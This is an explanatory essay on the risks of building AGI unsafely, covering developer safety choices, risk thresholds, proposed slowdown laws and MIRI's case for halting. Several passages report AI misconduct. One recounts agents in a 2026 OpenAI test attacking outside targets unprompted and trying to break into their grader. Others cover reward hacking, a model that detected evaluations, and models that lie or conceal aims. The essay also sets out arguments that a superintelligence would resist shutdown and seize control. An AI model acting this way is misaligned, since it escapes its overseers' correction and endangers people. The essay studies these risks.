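# The risks of building artificial general intelligence unsafely

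## Why how AGI is built is a separate question from when it arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers have no agreed test for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, plans for a demanding version of AGI, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task.

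Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend, and misalignment is a failure to match. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" more narrowly, to mean harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that it "knows" are wrong and that human checkers accept. They distinguish this from misuse, where a person directs the system to do the harm.

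Much of the danger from AGI may depend on what developers do while building it, though public debate tends to focus on when it will arrive.

### Where a developer makes safety choices

Developers build a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) in roughly five stages, and each stage requires them to make a decision about safety.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns by predicting large amounts of data. A developer can choose whether to remove texts on, say, weapons biology beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports early evidence that such filtering can keep models ignorant of complex scientific fields, though it does much less against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

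In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. Models sometimes get high scores in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Shah and colleagues advise caution about penalising the model whenever an automatic monitor detects this, because the penalty may teach the model to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

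At the testing stage, the developer decides how much outsiders may see. According to Ziosi and colleagues, assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, while deeper access raises worries about theft and trade secrets. A developer can also refuse access altogether. The news site MyJoyOnline relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the British government's AI testing institute.

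Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. The developer has to choose what the model may access on the company's computers. Shah and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. Outsiders know little about how companies make this choice. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that formal rules for internal deployment may be largely absent, even though the most advanced systems are often used inside the company first.

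Finally, at release, the developer can make a model with dangerous capabilities available to everyone or only to users it has vetted. Developers increasingly spread safeguards across several of these stages so that one failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth.

A developer faces all five choices whether the model arrives in 2028 or 2045, and would face most of them with any method that involves training a system and then deploying it.

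### The claim, and two others that resemble it

The central claim is that, for any given arrival date and technical method, the chance of disaster varies widely with how much care developers take.

"Disaster" also needs a definition, because people use it for quite different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of humanity but allow recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity never recovers its potential. The claim can hold for either kind, but the numbers would differ.

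The claim that the risk of disaster depends substantially on how carefully people build AGI doesn't specify how high that risk is. Somebody could accept it and still think that the best attainable care leaves a 30% chance of extinction. The claim would be false if disaster were either nearly certain or very unlikely regardless of how much care people took, and both of those views have defenders.

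In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on what builders and governments choose to do. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of ruin. But he runs a company that sells AI, and its existence is easier to justify if careful building works, so it makes sense to look for support elsewhere.

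*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, in which participants answered questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answered again. The experts judged the same five years under two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments carried on as usual, and in the second they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The mean probability of catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) from AI with dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% in the first scenario to 12% in the second. For misalignment, it fell by 8 percentage points, to 9%.

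The experts believe that moderate care would remove about half of the danger even if AGI arrived at the same time. This fits the claim reasonably well, with some reservations. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The scenario also covered governments as well as developers, and it left out expensive care. Finally, the results show only what the experts believe care would do.

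Delay makes AGI safer only if somebody uses the extra time to reduce the risks, and sometimes nobody can. People often miss this and confuse the central claim with the view that later is safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study, but that it makes sense now. An AGI that arrives in 2045 after two decades of neglect could well be more dangerous than one that arrives in 2030 after a few years of serious work. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, but they are very unsure, so they favour "anytime" safeguards, which a developer could put in place quickly whenever they were needed.

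The question of how AGI is built is also confused with the view that one method is safe. Some approaches offer stronger theoretical guarantees, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, but may not be ready in time, while rougher empirical ones are available sooner. Even a theoretical guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and a developer in a hurry can get the assumptions wrong or switch the safeguard off. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) framed the danger so that their analysis would still apply if techniques changed, and they treated the timeline as unknown. They also pointed out that a system might threaten human survival without ever reaching AGI, so the danger could begin before AGI arrives.

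The date AGI arrives, the method used to build it and the care developers take can all affect one another. If AGI arrives early, developers may have less time to take care. Care also costs money and makes systems less capable, and developers racing each other may be less willing to accept the expense or the lost capability. The central claim requires only that care still makes a large difference once the date and method are fixed.

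### What "safe" can mean

Nobody can build an AGI with no risk. Tests cover a finite number of situations, and a system in use will encounter others. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but grants that they will never be exactly zero.

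Older industries distinguish inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, which is the chance of serious harm that remains after all safeguards are in place. "Fully safe" then has to mean that residual risk is below some limit, which somebody has to choose.

In aviation and nuclear power, regulators set the acceptable level of risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example from each. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. As Ziosi and colleagues describe, AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do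 something dangerous but don't specify how likely the harm is.

AI researchers give probabilities far above these limits. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists this alongside Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25%, though Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction.

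A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is roughly 1% a year for every person alive, about a hundred times the level at which British regulators call a nuclear plant's risk unacceptable. The even spread is surely wrong on Hubinger's own view, because he calls the risk from existing models "low" and worries about systems that may soon be able to improve themselves. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) makes a similar comparison with commercial flights, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. The exact multiple in the title deserves little weight, because it compares a risk per flight with a risk per century, and the ratio depends on how one converts them.

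A bigger difficulty is that the two figures are different kinds of number. The aviation figure is a requirement, and engineers try to show that a design meets it by combining the known failure rates of its parts. They can check these calculations against decades of flights and accident investigations. Hubinger's figure is one person's degree of belief about an event that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control over an AI system, and Saeri and colleagues warn that even their panel averages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Informed people also disagree widely. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put extinction from AI at roughly 3% for the whole century, while Hubinger's figure is 10% or more for a tenth of that time. Axios writes that inside a laboratory, 10% can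 be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty".

The lack of data that keeps anyone from demonstrating a 10% risk also keeps anyone from demonstrating that the risk is as low as one in a million, so it should not reassure us. In aviation, a manufacturer that cannot show that its aircraft meets the limit may not fly passengers in it. Whether AI developers should bear the same burden of proof is a political question, with drawbacks either way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the policymakers' position an "evidence dilemma", since they may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

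### Small risks, many times over

We also need to say whether a limit on risk applies to each model or to all of them together. Developers will build a series of AGI models, each more capable than the last, and a risk that looks tolerable for one model can add up across the series.

Take a 1% chance of disaster in each of 20 successive generations. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.82. The chance of disaster somewhere along the line is therefore

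1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. To hold the total to 1%, each generation would have to stay near 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Current practice makes this easy to miss. Many developers assess marginal risk, meaning how much risk a new model adds relative to a baseline, which is sometimes their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues describe a possible "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each step looks small, but the baseline rises with every release and absolute risk grows unrecorded.

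Independence is a strong assumption, because successive models share data, methods and staff, and increasingly each one helps to build the next. If the risks were perfectly correlated, so that either every generation would fail or none would, the total risk over 20 generations would be just 1%. A case in between is more realistic. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the shared method has a hidden flaw, and the flaw would give each generation a separate 10% chance of disaster, then each generation's risk, as estimated at the start, is still 1%, but the total is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 9%.

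This kind of correlation lowers the total risk and also lets developers learn from experience. In the example, ten safe generations would cut the chance that the flaw exists from 10% to under 4%. But that inference holds only if the flaw is as dangerous in early models as in late ones, and Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as systems surpass their supervisors. If a flaw does no harm until models are very capable, a run of safe early models is little evidence that it is absent. Grey and Segerie also stress that an existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. Even lesser early faults may be hard to reverse.

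In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the Delphi researchers warn against combining their 24 probabilities into one figure, because the risk categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

People have proposed four responses to these risks. Some would build AGI carefully and slow the growth of capabilities, because they think precautions can reduce the risk to a tolerable level if capabilities don't outpace them. Others would stop, because they think no level of care now achievable is enough. A third group would build a different kind of system, one whose design removes the worst dangers. The rest would keep moving fast, because they think the danger is small or that delay would be more dangerous.

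## The view that AGI can be built safely if developers take care and slow down

The most developed case for building AGI carefully comes from two essays by Dario Amodei, from September and November 2026. Amodei believes people's choices determine how large the danger is, so he thinks they should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

### From "whether" to "how"

He argues from specific ways things could go wrong. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer chooses, or is forced by law, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A company can do each of these things well or badly.

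Amodei argues against the option of not building AGI at all. Many companies and countries can now build powerful AI, so if one careful company abstains, the others will carry on, and an authoritarian government may build it first. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not win, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also expects carefully built systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones, which gives careful developers another reason to stay in the field.

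### Why slow down in 2026

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models could hardly act on their own, let alone deceive people or break into computers. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He says that AI's growing part in its own development has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and he fears that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said in November that models could not yet build their successors without human help but might be able to "in the near future".

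The other was an incident in July 2026, during a test at OpenAI. A large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but precautions taken only at release would have come too late, because the attacks happened during testing.

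Amodei worries about a group of agents just as misaligned as these but more capable. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident, which was independently investigated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is good evidence that such misalignment exists. It is much weaker evidence for the forecast, which also depends on how fast defences improve. Amodei expects AI to help the defenders.

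He concludes that developers should "pace the frontier" by deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spend that time on alignment. Employees of AI companies had already used the phrase in July as the title of an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which *ModelTalk*, from the podcast ChinaTalk, treats as the start of the year's debate. The introduction to *Should We Pace AI Self Improvement*, by the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, identifies the largest open question in that debate as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

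### The race to the top

A careful company can make its own models safer, but most of the danger may come from other companies' models. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are workable and competitive pressure pushes its rivals to adopt them.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods, which rivals can copy, and risk analyses, which help the public judge the whole industry.

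The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own recollection, but at least one case is on record. In his September essay, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly as much access as an employee has. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on the day the essay appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, welcomed both promises but says the companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. His account suggests that a rival can copy a promise more easily than the practice.

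Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, because leading the field gives a company more influence over other companies' standards but also speeds the field up. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record on the whole supports the strategy.

Mowshowitz is less impressed, because he thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practice, which is a bad trade if even the best practice is "woefully inadequate". He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its good influence. Neither he nor Amodei measures how much influence it would lose.

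### Three steps and five principles

A company cannot slow the industry down just by setting an example. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Amodei's September plan has three steps meant to address this problem.

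1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some agreements of this kind, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

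The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* lists the kinds of international agreement the head of Anthropic has in mind, in order of difficulty: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, joint testing before release, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a broad slowdown or pause. He thinks a pause is unlikely any time soon, because a country could cheat and the others would struggle to find out.

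The speed limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei cites SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles, as a precedent. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The objection is strongest for agreements between rival countries. Within a single country, evaluators inside the companies could see what the computers were doing, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

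The plan had a bad start politically. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival companies supported the plan, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November, but a hotline doesn't slow AI development.

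The November essay turns from voluntary steps to law and proposes five principles for American legislation.

1. Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. They would also have to disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and could block the release of unsafe ones.
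3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. A waiting period would limit how quickly a new model could help to build a better one.
5. The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a more capable model if its safeguards had not improved to match.

Amodei thinks voluntary good conduct cannot replace such a law. The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he compares AI with aviation and medicines, where one company that breaks the rules can endanger the public even if most others are careful. The news site Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes his proposals as more detailed than those of other large AI companies, but also quotes critics who think they are far too weak.

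The magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reproduces Amodei's definition of the fourth and most specific principle. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and much longer if an authorised agency decided to extend the period, before using a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. NTV adds that he would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away.

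Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose that the first model takes 12 months to build, and that each new model, if the company puts it to work at once, halves the time needed for the next. The gaps between models are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. Because

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24,

any number of generations would fit into two years. Now add a three-month wait before each new model may help. The gaps become 12, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, and they never fall below three. The second model arrives in month 21 and the third in month 27. The wait hardly matters while progress is slow, but it triples a gap of six weeks, so it slows the loop most when the loop is running fastest.

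A company could keep using its older models during the wait, so some progress would continue, but only as fast as those models allowed. A company might also improve its models in many small steps, so that no new model counted as "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent that, regulators would need an agreed way to measure capability, but Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk, argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

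### OpenAI's proposal to limit intelligence itself

On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed a limit of their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable.

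Altman and Brockman's reason differs from that of Amodei, who fears that capabilities will outrun alignment and leave a powerful system with the wrong aims. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may escape human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, so they want society to decide how far AI may exceed people. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called this a high-level idea and said that "the details will matter a lot".

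To set the thresholds they suggest perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th token that actually came, and the passage has N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

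In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives prediction scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. A later model, scoring about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

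He acknowledges the measure's faults. Developers test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where that floor is, and near it a small improvement may go with a large gain in ability. Perhaps the most awkward fault is that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

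OpenAI's own figures show how much this last fault matters. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. It would also encourage a company close to the limit to put its effort into reinforcement learning, where gains don't show up in the score. OpenAI would therefore have to rely heavily on its "other evaluations".

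Outsiders cannot check the numbers either. The Greek technology site InfoCom, relaying a TechCrunch report, notes that OpenAI measured them on its own internal code and that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI does say that a developer at the first threshold should have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. For now, the proposal is a principle with a candidate measure, and it is less ready to become law than Amodei's waiting period.

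### Whether care is enough

Even if the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, much of it might remain when they are as careful as they can be. Mowshowitz raises this objection to Amodei, whose position he describes as the belief that "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular can build AGI safely, or why it would notice and stop if it couldn't.

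Mowshowitz concedes that developers can make the risks much worse by blundering, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems other than economic and social effects. The disagreement is over whether safeguards will also work on systems far more capable than their makers.

One partial reply in Amodei's essays is that researchers can now study real failures in working models, and that an extra year or two of this study could achieve a lot. This is a reason to expect progress, but whether it would be enough depends on whether later models fail in similar ways, and the essays' main evidence is about current models.

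The fifth legislative principle is a better reply. If the authorities could block a more capable model until its safeguards caught up, nobody would need to know in advance whether care will be enough at every level of capability. Development would stop once developers could no longer show that their care was enough. But this works only if the tests can distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well because it is being watched. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

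Mowshowitz therefore asks what would make the proposed rules effective. He supports compulsory risk reports with independent audits, but thinks a company could game them if it wanted to. He says Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. A power to block training would be effective if the officials who held it could recognise an inadequate safeguard and were willing to act.

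He also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. A universal pause would remove one of Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a pause, the worry about authoritarian states. The other two are the benefits of AI and the belief that people can build it safely, so his case would depend much more on that belief. Amodei's September essay discusses whether a global pause is feasible, which is a different question from whether it would be good.

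In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz extends the criticism beyond Anthropic to AI companies generally, saying that their plan amounts to improving present methods bit by bit and hoping for the best. ("Handoverism" is his term for planning to let AI systems take charge.) He knows of only one alternative that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligence. Altman and Brockman's proposal gives his criticism some support, because they accept that a company could solve alignment completely and still lose control. Unlike him, they think adjustable limits can prevent this.

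### The charge of self-interest

Critics also suspect that the argument serves the companies that make it. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported the accusation that Amodei exaggerates AI's risks to improve Anthropic's reputation and business. He answered that people can already verify some of his claims and that others will depend on the future. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

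Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei for being worried enough to ask for a slowdown without delaying Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf doubts that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interest can ever be aligned. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors can rely on government penalties.

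Self-interest could shape the proposals as well as the warnings. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A slowdown that applied to everyone might preserve the leading companies' advantage. In September, Amodei presented coordinated pacing as attractive partly because developers would not lose their commercial position.

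Since then, both Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed or paused some of their training, but the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that they kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone. One would expect this gap both from a company that cares about safety but fears losing ground by acting alone and from one that wants credit for caution while giving up little.

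The content of the proposed law is clearer evidence against the suspicion. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state ones, and protection from lawsuits for any company that complied. Amodei instead proposes that states could go further than the federal minimum, and that companies would remain liable for harm they caused through lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed every rule. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points. The November proposals also partly address Karpf's objection from September, because they would give the government power to block a model.

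People who have left the industry have less to gain from exaggeration. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 and, as Singh reports, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" while racing to build machines much smarter than people. His departure makes it harder to dismiss the danger as marketing, but it doesn't support Amodei's confidence that the companies can manage it. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious companies will take over if theirs stop, and theirs may help cause enormous harm if they continue, according to *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV.

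## The view that no present method is safe enough and development should stop

Amodei's case depends on his belief that care can reduce the risk enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, think that no amount of care is enough with present methods. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, which MIRI's researchers expect soon after AI reaches human-level generality.

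Lawfare quotes the central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares was slightly less absolute in an interview with Mounk, calling this "the most likely outcome". In MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

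### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Developers grow models by training and do not design them. Engineers write a learning algorithm, which then sets billions of numbers inside the model automatically. They can read every number, but they can't tell from them why the model made a given choice, and they can't set them by hand to give it a chosen aim. In a March 2026 talk reported by The Tech (2026), Soares said that AI "behaves like an organism".
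2. Training does not fix what a model comes to want. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would take control from people. "Want" here means only that a system keeps steering towards some result and works around obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does. Being shut down or retrained is an obstacle to almost any aim, and resources help with almost any aim. A system far better than people at science and strategy would win the resulting conflict.
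4. Nobody can retry after the first failure at sufficient capability. Developers can test their methods only on models too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on a model that could. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, calls this the fundamental difficulty. MIRI compares such testing to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you're watching.

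If all this is right, differences in care between companies matter little. A careful company runs more tests and trains away more bad behaviour, but it still ends up with a system whose aims it didn't choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company has a 99% chance of causing extinction and a careful one 95%. Care then makes survival five times as likely, but extinction is still nearly certain. MIRI therefore rejects the idea that the right people need to build superintelligence before the wrong people do.

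It also argues that money probably would not help much, because too few experts can recognise a fatal flaw in a proposed solution, and whoever set up a crash programme would need the same expertise to choose those experts.

This view contradicts the claim that the risk depends heavily on how carefully people build AGI, but only for present methods. MIRI expects that safe superintelligence is possible in principle, perhaps after several generations of research. On this view, how people build it would matter a great deal then, but the careful choice for now is not to build it.

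### How well the premises stand up

The first premise is well supported. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting the insides of models, has said it would be "absolutely ridiculous" to infer from progress in his field that researchers have the problem under control. Researchers do have some control over models. In 2024, for example, Anthropic altered Claude internally so that it related every request to the Golden Gate Bridge. But changing one feature falls far short of choosing what a model will pursue.

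The behavior of current models also gives some support to the claim that training doesn't fix aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that models lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' best efforts. MIRI cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model kept secret instructions hidden during evaluations. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment shows that a model can conceal an aim but gives little evidence about whether harmful aims arise by themselves. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is better evidence, because nobody had asked the agents to carry it out.

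This shows that training instils aims imperfectly. The argument depends on the aims being so far from what developers intended that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and the comparison with evolution may exaggerate how likely that is. Evolution involved no foresight or checks on what people wanted, while developers can test and retrain AI systems as they go. Dog breeders have produced reliably friendly animals by selecting on behaviour and appearance alone. MIRI's supporters can reply that dogs remained less intelligent than their breeders, whereas a superintelligence would be more intelligent than its developers. MIRI gives the example of a tiger trained not to eat its keeper. The tiger has learned to associate certain acts with punishment but doesn't share the keeper's wish to live.

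The evidence on persistence is also mixed. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned further ahead than its predecessors, was more persistent in its tasks. This fits the prediction that long tasks require persistence, but a model can persist at an assigned task without having a goal of its own that it would protect from retraining.

Critics have mostly attacked the single-attempt premise. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* traces roughly the first two-thirds of the book to a story, told mainly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI improves itself explosively. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp threshold between AIs too weak to help much with alignment and AIs too dangerous to use. If capabilities grow gradually, researchers can study each model before building a slightly stronger one, and may use it to help align the next.

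A commenter on the same review replied that gradual growth still leads to a model that could take over with, say, 95% confidence, and that no earlier model will have been in that position. Whether people get a warning first depends partly on how long misaligned models wait before trying. A model that tries as soon as it has a 10% chance of success will fail nine times out of ten, and people will probably notice, whereas one that waits for a 95% chance will fail only one time in 20. OpenAI's agents were not trying to take over the world, but they revealed their misalignment long before they could do irreparable damage. Gradual development therefore weakens the premise if early models are as clumsy as these agents and their faults resemble those of later models, but it doesn't remove the premise, because nobody can be sure of either condition.

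Scher and colleagues accept that using early AGI for alignment research might work if developers became much more cautious. But they call it an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be misaligned.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that predictions of doom can't be falsified. The objection has some force, because if a misaligned superintelligence would behave well until it could win, no amount of good behaviour counts against the theory. But the same problem makes it hard to show that a superintelligence is safe. The evidence supports a serious risk, but a probability of doom above 90% depends on a strong form of the single-attempt premise that nobody has established.

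### Risking everyone's life without asking

People can support a halt even if they think disaster is unlikely. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Anyone sensible would refuse. In his view, AI companies are taking a similar gamble with eight billion lives, without knowing the odds or asking people's permission.

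Häggström's precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this and found it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström finds an "eerily similar" caution in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources. OpenAI released the model, just as the Manhattan Project had gone ahead with the test. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* points out that Germany had surrendered before the test.

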